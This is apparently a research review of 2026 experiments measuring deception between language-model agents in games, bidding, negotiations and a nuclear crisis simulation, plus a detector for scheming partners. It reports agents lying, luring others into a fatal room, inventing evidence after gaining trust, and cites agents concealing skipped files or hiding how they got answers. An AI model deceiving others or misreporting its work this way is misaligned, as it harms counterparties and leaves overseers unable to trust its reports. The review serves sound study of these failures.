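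The theorem gives the same sum as a limit on what the agent loses by following the plan that looks best in simulation. With the usual definition of this error, that limit should be twice as large, because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the one it rejects. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of buyers will accept one offer and 59% will accept another, but the real figures are 50% and 69%. Each prediction is off by 10 points, but the agent chooses the first offer and loses 19 points. The loss still grows only linearly with the error.

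In the price game, any deal is worth 20 in total, so an agent's gain usually comes from the other side. The combined reward rises only if the two sides reach agreement more often. Liu and colleagues also tested a resource exchange, in which each side starts with 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of another it values at 2.5 each. The resource one side values less is the one the other values more. If each side trades away all of the resource it values less, the combined value of their holdings rises from 50 to 150. The combined value was highest when both sides used simulation, so the method can help agents find good trades as well as claim a larger share.

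The results show that simulation gave the agent an advantage, but not how the agent persuaded its opponents or whether it used false claims to do so. It could send any text, so a seller with a cost of 43 could have claimed a cost of 55. Some of the personas that Liu and colleagues tried in a preliminary test called for pretence, including one that told the model to "fake being desperate". They measured rewards, the accuracy of the simulations, the variety of the messages and the number of tokens, but not deception.

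## How often do language-model agents deceive each other?

Several experiments from 2026 studied deception between agents. They used ordinary language models with no added simulator, so they show how often such agents mislead each other but not whether they do so because they predict the other side's response. In one game, the deception rate ranged from 6% for one model to 100% for three others. The results also depend on how strongly the researchers invited the agents to lie and what they counted as deception.

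### Agents whose role calls for deception

In the party game Among Us, some players are secretly impostors, who win by killing enough of the others without getting caught. The rest, called crewmates, win by finishing a set of tasks or voting out every impostor. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-only games, each with four to eight agents based on Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Whenever an agent reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors discussed for three rounds and then voted.

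Milkowski and Weninger used another language model, Gemini, to sort deceptive utterances into types. Equivocation, or vague language that misleads, made up 91.2% of them. For example, an agent might admit being near the storage room but claim not to have really seen what happened. False statements made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The other 6% or so were missing or impossible to classify.

These figures describe how the agents deceived, but the paper gives no overall rate of deception. It also lists no category for honest speech, so some of the equivocation may have been vague but harmless. About 98% of what the agents said was an instruction or suggestion, such as a proposal to check a particular room. A suggestion can't be false the way a report can, which may partly explain why the agents made few false statements.

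No type of deception predicted which side would win. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as agents becoming evasive under suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so agents have more opportunities to speak.

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) placed 150 "blue" agents and 100 "red" agents in a simplified New York City. The blue agents tried to reach their destinations, while the red agents tried to manipulate them, by talking to them, into taking routes past billboards. No agent could see another's colour. All used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which the researchers retrained ten times on the results of earlier runs.

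Even in the run where the blue agents did best at avoiding billboards, 70.7% of them visited at least one. They rejected more than 90% of the red agents' individual suggestions to visit one. But when a blue agent initially rejected such a suggestion, red agents eventually manipulated it in 84.6% of cases, by the researchers' count.

The 70.7% measures where the blue agents went, not how many false statements the red agents made. Some blue agents may have passed a billboard on a route they had chosen themselves, and the main results include no city without red agents for comparison. Sinha and colleagues report what they call a counterfactual comparison, in which 56.6% of the blue agents that met a red agent only once visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that had several such meetings. But this compares different agents rather than replaying the same journey with a meeting removed.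 An agent that wandered for longer would have met more red agents and passed more billboards anyway.

The researchers also asked three language models to rate how well blue agents had resisted manipulation. Their agreement score was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they rated whether an agent was heading sensibly towards its destination, the score was 0.65. The models could read each agent's reasoning as well as its route, so manipulation over a series of conversations may be hard to recognise even with that much information.

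In the game Werewolf, two werewolves hide among six villagers and kill one of them each night unless a player called the Doctor protects the victim. Another player, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night. Each day, everyone discusses whom to suspect and votes someone out. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed one player's goal while leaving its role the same. The player wanted its own team to win, the opposing team to win, or only to survive. The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of goal, role and model, using Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 mini.

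When every player was loyal, the villagers won about 71% of games. Having one player on their side whose only goal was to survive reduced this by about 14 percentage points on average, although the difference was statistically significant for only a few combinations of model and role. The survival goal also made Seers share less information with their own team. They revealed their role in 20% of their messages, compared with 36% for loyal Seers. Doctors with this goal protected themselves more often. With Qwen 3.5, they did so 38% of the time, compared with 6% for loyal Doctors.

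A Seer whose goal was for its team to lose did the most damage, in one case reducing the villagers' win rate by 57 percentage points. Some of these Seers reasoned that they should first gain trust by reporting genuine discoveries and then invent evidence against innocent players. Fauchard and colleagues did not count false statements, so their experiment shows how much a disloyal agent can harm its team but not how often agents lied.

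### Bidders that may lie

Agents competing for business deals have a reason to lie even when no one assigns them a deceptive role. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most 5,000 dollars. One bidder could build it for 3,500 dollars but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least 6,500 dollars. Each bidder knows its own true costs and abilities, but the client sees only what the bidders say.

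The bidders used six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. An older model, GPT-4o, played the client and audited the bidders by comparing each statement with the bidder's true profile. The default instructions told bidders to highlight their strengths and persuade the client. Another version allowed them to misrepresent their costs or abilities if this would help them win. The table shows the range of results across all pairings in debates where the bidders could question each other.

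| Measure | Default instructions | Permission to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which a bidder said something false | 80–92% | 86–100% |
| False claims per bidder in each session | 2.9–3.7 | 3.9–4.8 |
| Turns containing a false claim | 34–64% | 56–82% |

Most bidders lied even without permission, so permission mainly made them lie more often within a session. The scenarios encourage lying. In the example, neither bidder can meet both requirements, the client has to rely on their promises, and the winner never has to deliver anything. A bidder that admits its weakness could easily lose to one that hides it.

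Ying and colleagues conclude that permission to deceive increased deception without making agents more successful. But each debate had one winner and both bidders received the same permission, so the average win rate was bound to stay at 50%. To find out whether deception helps a bidder win, the researchers would have to give permission to only one bidder.

The paper also reports tests in which each bidder sent a single message, and those results contain two unexplained problems. First, neither bidder won more than 12% of the time, even though the client's instructions told it to name a winner. Second, because each bidder had only one turn, the paper's formulas should give the same figure for the share of sessions with a false claim and the share of turns with one. For Qwen under the default instructions, these figures are 88% and 52%.

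In another experiment, an agent reviewed the result of one session, including feedback from the client, and rewrote its own instructions. Under the default instructions, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Its false claims per session rose only from 3.5 to 3.9, so more lying probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The feedback may have helped it write better bids.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a whole population has adopted it, a few agents that behave differently cannot take over. An experiment in which an agent rewrites its instructions once can't establish that deception is stable in this sense, but it does suggest that agents left to improve by themselves will not necessarily become more honest.

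Telling agents to be honest had mixed results. In a smaller test with 10 scenarios, some agents were advised not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every session after this advice. It lied in fewer turns than agents without the advice, but it and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, versus about 3.7 for the others. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as more intense rhetoric, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The advised agents still had permission to deceive, so their instructions conflicted.

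### Announcing one attack and making another

A lie about future plans is harder to identify than a lie about a price or a deadline. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, built a game in which 20 agents, all based on GPT-5 mini, develop industries and armies while using up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Each turn, an agent can attack one neighbour and announce whom it will attack next turn, if anyone. (The researchers misled the agents too, by telling them that green energy would regenerate the biosphere.)

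Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did next. They found that 44% of the announcements were false when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when the instructions allowed it.

Most false announcements were of two kinds. In a diversion, the agent announced one target and attacked another. Diversions rose from 17% to 34% of announcements when lying was allowed. In a bluff, the agent announced an attack but attacked nobody. Inferred from the other figures, the share of bluffs rose from roughly 26% to 30%. Only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack, but that share depends on how often agents promised peace.

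Some of these "lies" may have been changes of mind. An agent could announce an attack it planned to carry out, then call it off after discovering that its neighbour had built a larger army. The 44% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of announcements that were intentional lies. The increase of 21 percentage points is better evidence of intentional lying, because permission to lie gives an agent no obvious reason to change its plans more often.

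Among groups that couldn't see who had been truthful, the average survival rate rose from 26% to 40% when lying was allowed, and the agents preserved more of the biosphere. Attacks increased slightly, so Bhandary and colleagues don't interpret this as a more peaceful outcome. Showing agents their neighbours' records of honesty also helped groups survive, but the overall rate of lying stayed about the same.

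### One agent with a secret

In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents each have to choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is the "death room". One agent receives a private message identifying the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 seconds in which they can also vote for a room. No agent is assigned a deceptive role, and the instructions don't mention lying.

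An agent scores 2 points if it is alone in a food room, 1 if it shares with one other agent, and nothing if it shares with two or more. An agent in the death room loses a point. The informed agent has a reason to keep quiet, because if one of the others enters the death room, the remaining three can have a food room each and score 2. If everyone avoids the death room, two agents have to share, and an informed agent with the same chance of sharing as the others would expect 1.5 points.

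Honesty is better for the group, which can score 6 points in total if everyone knows where the death room is, compared with 5 if one agent enters it. The informed agent can also do just as well by being honest, if it manages to claim a room after giving the warning.

The researchers tested eight models in 392 games, with each model as the informed agent in 49 of them. They classified the informed agent as deceptive if it kept the information to itself and did not use it to help the others. By this standard, 73% of the games involved deception:

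- Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in every game.
- GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 90% of its games, GLM-5.2 in 78% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%.
- The overall average implies a rate of about half for GPT-5.6 Luna.
- GPT-5.6 Terra was deceptive in only 6%.

The experiment gave no evidence that more capable models are more honest. Both stronger Claude models were more deceptive than Sonnet, and the most honest GPT model by far was Terra, the middle one in capability. With only three models in each family, the experiment can't establish a general trend.

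The models also deceived in different ways. Opus (90% of its games) and Fable (82%) usually lured another agent by proposing that it take the death room. Grok more often withheld what it knew (69%), either by staying silent or by going along with a plan that put someone in the death room. An informed agent made a plainly false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games.

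Deception made little difference to the outcome. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of games, and this varied little with how it behaved. At least one other agent entered the death room in 95% of games without an explicit warning and 81% of games with one. The other agents often doubted the warnings, and those that did were about twice as likely to enter the death room as those that didn't (44% compared with 21%). Their doubt was understandable, since they had no reason to think that anyone knew where the death room was.

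Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Sol's deception rate fell from 90% to zero and Opus's from 100% to 18%, while Fable and Grok remained highly deceptive. In the 229 games where the informed agent was now honest, another agent entered the death room only once.

The researchers suggest that the others put more pressure on the informed agent to identify itself, so it could no longer stay silent and had to either tell the truth or lie. The number of games with plainly false statements rose from 1 to 42, with Grok responsible for 28 of them. In nearly all of these games, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. The extra sentence in the instructions therefore made most models more honest but led others to lie instead of staying silent.

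### Why can't the rates be combined?

An average of the rates in these experiments would have no clear meaning, because the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Result without permission or an assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Milkowski and Weninger | Types of deceptive utterance | None, because impostors had an assigned role |
| Sinha and colleagues | Blue agents that visited a billboard | None, because red agents had an assigned role |
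| Fauchard and colleagues | Wins, votes and messages that revealed a role | None |
| Ying and colleagues | Sessions with at least one false claim | 80–94% |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Announcements that did not match the next move | 44% |
| Casey and colleagues | Games in which the informed agent neither shared nor helpfully used its information | 73% |

An agent's measured deception rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per turn or per session. Suppose a bidder has a 40% chance of saying something false in each turn, independently of the other turns. The chance that it says nothing false in a five-turn session is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the same behaviour gives a deception rate of 40% per turn and 92% per session. An agent that talks for longer will have a higher per-session rate even if its statements are no less reliable.

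The definition can also change which model looks worst. If withholding didn't count as deception in the death-room game, Grok's rate would fall from 100% to 31%, while Opus would still be at 90% or more. If only plainly false statements counted, the rate across all models would fall from 73% to less than 1%. That definition would be too narrow, since an agent that recommends the death room to someone is clearly misleading them. Under the causal-game definition, luring would count as deception if the informed agent was trying to get the other to act as if the room were safe. Whether silence counted as deception would again depend on which alternative an auditor compares it with.

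Ying and colleagues' auditor looked for statements that contradicted a bidder's profile, so a bidder that left out an important weakness without denying it could pass as honest. Casey and colleagues would probably have classified that omission as deceptive. Bhandary and colleagues' measure only compares words with later actions, so it doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or beliefs.

The averages also depend on which models were tested. If Casey and colleagues had replaced Terra with a model that deceived every time, their overall rate would have risen from 73% to about 85%. Most of the experiments used language models to classify behaviour, with small checks against human judgment. In the death-room game, people agreed with the automatic classification 85% of the time on average, but they checked only 24 games.

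### Does the game framing inflate the rates?

All of these agents were acting out invented situations, and most were playing games in which deception is a normal tactic. A language model's training data probably includes many accounts of people bluffing at Werewolf or in business. The model could behave like a character in one of these accounts without being inclined to deceive anyone when it handles a real contract.

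This objection is strongest for Among Us and Werewolf, where an impostor has to mislead others to play well and everyone knows there are impostors in the game. The uninformed agents in the death-room game had no such warning, so they could not have accepted in advance that somebody might use secret information against them.

The instructions in that game still gave the informed agent reasons to keep its secret, because they told every agent to maximise its score and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that dishonesty is a rational strategy in their game and that a model may care less about the consequences because it is only a game. In one version, they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus became noticeably more honest, with its rate of dishonesty falling from 100% to 76%. The other models may have thought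 of the deaths as fictional or given little weight to harming another agent, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Some of the bidders' explanations support the objection too. After bidding with permission to deceive, Qwen defended withholding information by pointing to its instructions, and Kimi compared its misleading statements to the bluffing people expect in negotiations. These explanations may not reveal why the models behaved as they did, but Qwen's instructions did allow deception.

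Game framing doesn't fully explain the deception, however. In the death-room game, Terra and Fable received the same instructions, but one deceived in 6% of games and the other in all of them. Telling all the agents that one of them had the information sharply reduced deception in most models, even though they were still playing a game with the same scoring. The bidding scenarios looked much more like ordinary business, and the default rates there were at least 80%. But those scenarios rewarded false promises, so they don't show what the same models would do for a client who could check the work.

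Casey and colleagues also tested two methods for making a model more honest. They used an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the informed agent and a different set of partners, so the results aren't directly comparable with the main ones. Activation steering, which adjusts the network's internal activity while it runs, reduced deception from 86% of games to none at full strength. A form of training on honest answers reduced it to 6%. Researchers had developed both methods on tasks where a model answers questions about itself. The methods' success in the game suggests that the deception there had something in common with dishonesty elsewhere, though it doesn't show how often the unmodified model would deceive people in real use.

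Models may also detect that researchers are testing them. Casey and colleagues argue that this should make models behave better, in which case the measured rates of deception would be too low. That is plausible for a model that recognises a safety test, but a model that recognises only a game might lie more, so the measured rates could be too low or too high.

Researchers could settle the question by running the same task twice, with identical incentives and private information, but describing it as a game in one version and as real work in the other. Until they do this for these scenarios, the rates are best treated as evidence of what the models will do under particular instructions. That is still relevant to deployed agents, because a company's negotiating agent also has a role, a goal and private information. If it tricks a supplier into a bad contract, the supplier loses the same amount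 whether or not the model treated the negotiation as role-play.

There is also evidence of deceptive behaviour outside games. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs, the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they concealed the gap or falsely claimed to have finished. Casey and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Some of these agents tested ways to hide how they had obtained their answers to a task. In both cases, the agents were misleading or preparing to mislead the people who relied on their work, so neither case is much evidence of how often agents deceive each other.

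## Does a better model of the other side produce more manipulation?

In Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game, deception depends on prediction because the depth-one sender always takes the action that its opponent model predicts will pay best. A language model won't necessarily act on its predictions this way. It could infer exactly what its partner wants and use that information to please the partner, or not use it at all.

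### What experiment would settle it?

To test whether a better model of the other side produces more manipulation, a researcher would have to change how well an agent can predict its partner, keep everything else the same, and measure how often the agent misleads the partner and how much the partner loses. Comparing a strong language model with a weak one isn't enough, because the strong one probably also bargains better and writes more convincing lies.

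In the lamp negotiation, a researcher could give some sellers an accurate description of their buyer and others an equally long description of a different buyer, while keeping the language model, instructions, payoffs and buyers the same. The researcher would have to check that the accurate description improved the sellers' predictions.

Even then, a better opponent model can cost the buyer money without any manipulation, since a seller that knows the buyer's budget can simply ask for more. To separate the two effects, the researcher could run each version twice, once with a filter that blocks misleading messages and once without it. These are invented results for the buyer's average gain, out of the 30 dollars at stake:

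| Seller's description of the buyer | Honest messages only | Any message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15 | 14 |
| Accurate | 12 | 7 |

The accurate description costs the buyer 3 dollars when the seller must be honest and 7 dollars when it can say anything. The 4-dollar difference, (14 − 7) − (15 − 12), is the harm from manipulation that the better opponent model makes possible. A difference of zero would mean that better prediction only made the seller a tougher bargainer. Repeating the test at several levels of accuracy, or several depths of mentalising, would show whether deception increases steadily with either.

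Three studies from 2026 each cover part of this design.

### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) varied what agents knew about their partners. Pairs of agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery date and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms. Some agents also received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each version, mainly with Qwen3-235B, an open model.

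Another language model measured the agents' beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before each message. A belief counted as correct if the agent named one of the partner's five most important terms and which way the partner wanted it to go. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. Agents without the list did worse, but better than chance. The informed agents were given the answers in their instructions, so their accuracy shows that they took notice of the list, not that they could work out a stranger's preferences.

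The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is an agent's ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The buyer scored higher when only the seller had the list than when neither side did, but the scores appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If each failure counts as zero, the buyer's average is 0.56 when only the seller has the list and 0.57 when neither side does, so the buyer's gain disappears. The seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, so the list didn't help the seller and may have hurt it. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another open model, DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 without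 causing more failures. The seller's score fell by 0.016, which could easily be chance.

To find out why the list didn't help, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one:

- **Concession** = Σ max(0, d × Δ), summed over the terms the agent mentions when reasoning about its partner. Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term, and d is +1 or −1 depending on which way the agent thinks the partner wants that term to go.
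- **Own gain** = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ) × Δ, averaged over the agent's own K most important terms. θ is the weight the agent gives a term, so a change it likes counts as positive.

A good bargainer would combine concessions with gains in the same offer. When these agents conceded something, their own gain was typically close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

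Sellers seem to have used the list to decide what to give the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price for the car as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than 1,000 dollars. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

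These agents received the list with instructions to use the partner's critical items as leverage and never to concede anything for free. They therefore had tactical coaching as well as information, which should have made exploitation more likely.

Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for. Informed agents then failed to agree in 20% of negotiations, up from 13%, and their deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, a buyer made a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by adding accessories and cutting the allowance back to $5,000, which undid the buyer's proposed trade, although each proposal was sensible on its own.

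The experiment's list did not include the worst deal the partner would accept, so an agent could not have calculated how far to push. Cosentino and colleagues also didn't measure deception. They show that knowing a partner's preferences did not help these agents profit from that partner, but an informed seller could have lied more often and still bargained badly.

### Reading the messages

Most agents have to infer their partner's preferences from the conversation. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this, using 160 negotiations between agents from two unnamed model families. The agents bargained over five issues, and both sides wanted the same outcome on one of them. Agents were instructed to describe their priorities truthfully in half the negotiations and were permitted to misrepresent them in the other half.

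The researchers then held the transcripts fixed and asked a language model 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one thing at a time. When the model answered as one of the negotiators, with that negotiator's private payoffs, it named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When it answered as an outsider reading the same transcript, it was right 53.8% of the time. The 2.6-point difference between the two roles could be due to chance.

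So the messages and offers alone were enough to produce all of the measured accuracy. The original negotiators may still have known more. One model answered every question, including those addressed to a negotiator, and it worked from the transcript, not from the negotiators' thoughts while bargaining.

Some of the outsider's apparent insight came from its own preferences. The researchers gave it payoffs of its own, which had no bearing on what the partner wanted. It was right 66.6% of the time when its payoffs matched the partner's and 51.6% when they were reversed. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone made a difference of only 5.3 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference.

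Li and colleagues also asked the negotiator what the partner believed about the negotiator's own top priority. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time. A negotiator that always named its real top priority would have matched only 51.2% of the time, because that is how often the partner's belief was correct. A deceiver needs to recognise false beliefs to know whether a lie has worked. But the same model supplied both the belief and the prediction from the same transcript, so the 72.5% may largely reflect how consistently one model reads a conversation.

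The results provide little evidence about whether better opponent models cause harm. Agents lost 19.5% of the available joint value without permission to misrepresent their priorities and 21.6% with it, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 4.8 percentage points. They lost 20.0% in negotiations with above-average accuracy about the partner and 21.3% in the rest. These figures combine both sides' losses, so they don't show whether one agent gained at the other's expense, and Li and colleagues did not count false statements. They acknowledge that they measured accuracy only after the negotiations, and suggest varying it beforehand by telling agents more or less about their partners, much as Cosentino and colleagues had done.

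### Forecasts and signals in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made forecasting a separate step. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its rival, forecast the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

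| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Action matched signal | Action exceeded signal | Action fell short of signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The forecasts were often good, but some of the wrong ones had serious consequences. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would do no more than demonstrate a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won the game.

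Payne treats the gaps between what the models signal and what they do as a measure of deception. Some of the models' private reasoning supports this interpretation, such as the remark that a rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". But the figures have several problems as measures of how often the models deceive.

An action counted as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points on the escalation scale. The conventional options are close together, so a model could announce economic sanctions (30), send in ground troops (70), and still count as matching. The nuclear options are further apart, so a single step between them usually counted as a mismatch. This probably explains part of Payne's finding that Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but 27% at middle levels.

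The game also made some nuclear actions more extreme at random, to represent accidents. One of Payne's main examples of deception was the result of such an accident. GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose that action, but the game raised it to all-out nuclear war (1,000), which is the action in the record.

The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of when the rival saw each signal. According to the appendix, the rival saw it only on the following turn, when it could also see the action, but another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn. If the appendix is right, a model could use signals to build a reputation, but a false signal could not have misled the rival about the current turn.

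Gemini was the worst forecaster of the three models but had the most mismatches. If better forecasting led to more deception, Claude might be expected to have the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Payne never turned the forecasting step off, so the study can't show what forecasting contributed. The findings had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science covered them in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

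### What happens without an opponent model?

A few experiments compare agents with and without some form of opponent model, but part of the difference can result from how the agents are defined. *Belief Without Behavior*, for example, rules out deception in advance for the agents that do not model their partner's beliefs.

The poker study *Readable Minds* gave some agents a memory for notes on their opponents. Its count of bluffs based on an opponent model has the same problem, but the notes are more informative. Agents changed their play markedly after first writing down a label for an opponent, but only 55.4% of 56 labels were directionally correct, which is statistically no better than guessing. An opponent model can evidently change what an agent does without being accurate, so an experiment has to measure accuracy separately.

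Switching a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off may not be a reliable way to vary how well it understands others. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, lost most of the comparisons on another, and did worse in every pairing on the third. The benchmarks were question-answering tests, not games, so they don't directly measure deception. But a researcher who compared the two kinds of model in a negotiation could not assume that the reasoning model understood its opponent better.

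Incentives can also matter more than any fixed skill at modelling others. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six repeated games, and the share of commitments each model broke ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken commitments, the agents had usually planned to break them. Breaking a commitment did not reliably benefit the agent that broke it, and in some groups it accompanied cooperative behaviour.

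### Can the models not plan, or do the tasks not bring it out?

One explanation for the results of the car negotiations is that language models can predict a partner but can't yet use the prediction to plan. The agents had accurate beliefs, instructions to maximise their own score and advice about leverage, and they still gave things away. Liu and colleagues' price-bargaining experiments also support this explanation, because a Qwen3 seller gained a lot when separate code simulated the partner's replies for it. Cosentino and colleagues suggest that better results will require an explicit search over sequences of offers.

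The other explanation is that the models can plan, but the task did not encourage them to. The car agents' instructions also said that making a deal was important and that any deal above their minimum was better than none. From turn 16, the instructions urged them to reach an agreement. A seller with those instructions and a list of the buyer's wishes might reasonably use the list to close the sale.

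GPT-5.2's results in the nuclear games show how much the task can matter. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight when the game had a deadline. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale. Anyone who had seen only the open-ended games would have concluded that it could not turn its analysis into effective action. (The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.)

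Poor planning is the more convincing explanation for the car negotiations. An agent eager for a deal can still ask for something in return, and these agents gained little even when they had to write down a trade before each offer. A direct test would give the same list to two more groups of agents, one with no pressure to reach a deal and one with a program that simulates the partner's replies. If only the group with the program did better, planning would be the missing ability.

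However, weak planning over many turns offers limited protection against deception, because some lies need hardly any planning. A bidder that knows a client wants delivery within 14 days can falsely claim it can meet that deadline, and bidders in Ying and colleagues' scenarios had reason to do so. This is much easier than coordinating concessions on ten terms over 20 turns.

The results may not hold for other models. Cosentino and colleagues tested only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon. Casey and colleagues used more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the death-room game, but they did not vary how well the informed agent could predict the others.

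## Can manipulation be detected from messages and moves?

A buyer's agent normally sees only what the seller's agent says and does, not its private instructions or the inside of its network. A marketplace that hosts agents from many companies may have the same limitation. Two research groups have built detectors that work within it. One runs inside the potential victim, which compares its partner's behaviour with that of every type of partner it can model. The other is for a third party, such as a marketplace, and estimates whether the sender of a proposal could gain by breaking its word.

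### Noticing a partner that fits no model

In the undefended ultimatum game, the receiver never realised that a scheming sender was only pretending to make random offers. Alon and colleagues point out that it could still have noticed that the offers were odd for all three types of sender it knew about. They call their detector the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph. In each round, the receiver goes through these steps:

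1. **Simulate.** For each type of sender it knows, it generates many sequences of offers that such a sender might have made so far, along with the rewards it would have earned from them.
2. **Check the moves.** It tests whether the real offers are typical of that type.
3. **Check the reward.** It tests whether its own total reward is close to what that type would have given it.
4. **Cross off types.** A type that fails either check is out for the rest of the game, because the mechanism assumes that a sender never changes type.
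5. **Choose a policy.** If at least one type is left, the receiver plays as usual. If none is left, it switches to a defensive policy.

There are two versions of the check on moves. The simpler one compares frequencies. A type passes if, for every possible action a,

|observed share of a − expected share of a| ≤ δ × expected share of a

A random sender chooses each of the 11 offers about 9% of the time. If the real sender makes the same offer in 6 of 12 rounds, that offer's share is 50%, and the sender passes as random only if δ is at least 4.5. But a small δ is too strict in a short game. With δ = 0.1, each offer's share must be between about 8.2% and 10%. Over 12 rounds, at least one of the 11 offers must appear twice, which gives it a share of at least 17%, so every sequence fails, including those from a sender that really is random. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the length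 of the game.

The frequency test also assumes that a sender's choices don't depend on what happened earlier. This is wrong for senders that raise their offers after a refusal, so Alon and colleagues devised a second test that uses gzip, a file-compression program that shortens repeated patterns. The receiver compresses each simulated sequence and the real one, then checks whether the real sequence's compression ratio falls between the δ and 1 − δ quantiles of the simulated ratios. With δ = 0.1, the middle 80% counts as typical.

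The undefended receiver was fooled because it considered only how likely each exact sequence was. Measuring how well a sequence compresses avoids this problem. Most of a random sender's sequences are jumbled and compress poorly, so a run of tiny offers, which compresses very well, is unusual.

The check on reward works the same way, with a parameter ω. The receiver's total reward has to fall between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals. A receiver that accepts 12 random offers expects to earn about 6, and with ω = 0.3 its total would have to be between roughly 5.4 and 6.6. If the sender has offered 0.1 every time, the total is only 1.2, so it fails the check. An unexpectedly high reward also fails, although a designer could change this.

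A larger δ therefore loosens the frequency test but tightens the compression test. According to one passage in the paper, a small ω narrows the acceptable range of rewards, but in the published algorithm it widens the range. The algorithm's version fits the paper's account of what happened with random senders.

### The victim's defensive policy

Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it can no longer predict its partner, but it can assume that its partner can predict it. Its defensive policy in the ultimatum game is a "grim trigger" that refuses every offer for the rest of the game, so both sides earn nothing. The policy is meant to deter deception, since a sender that can simulate the receiver can predict the refusals.

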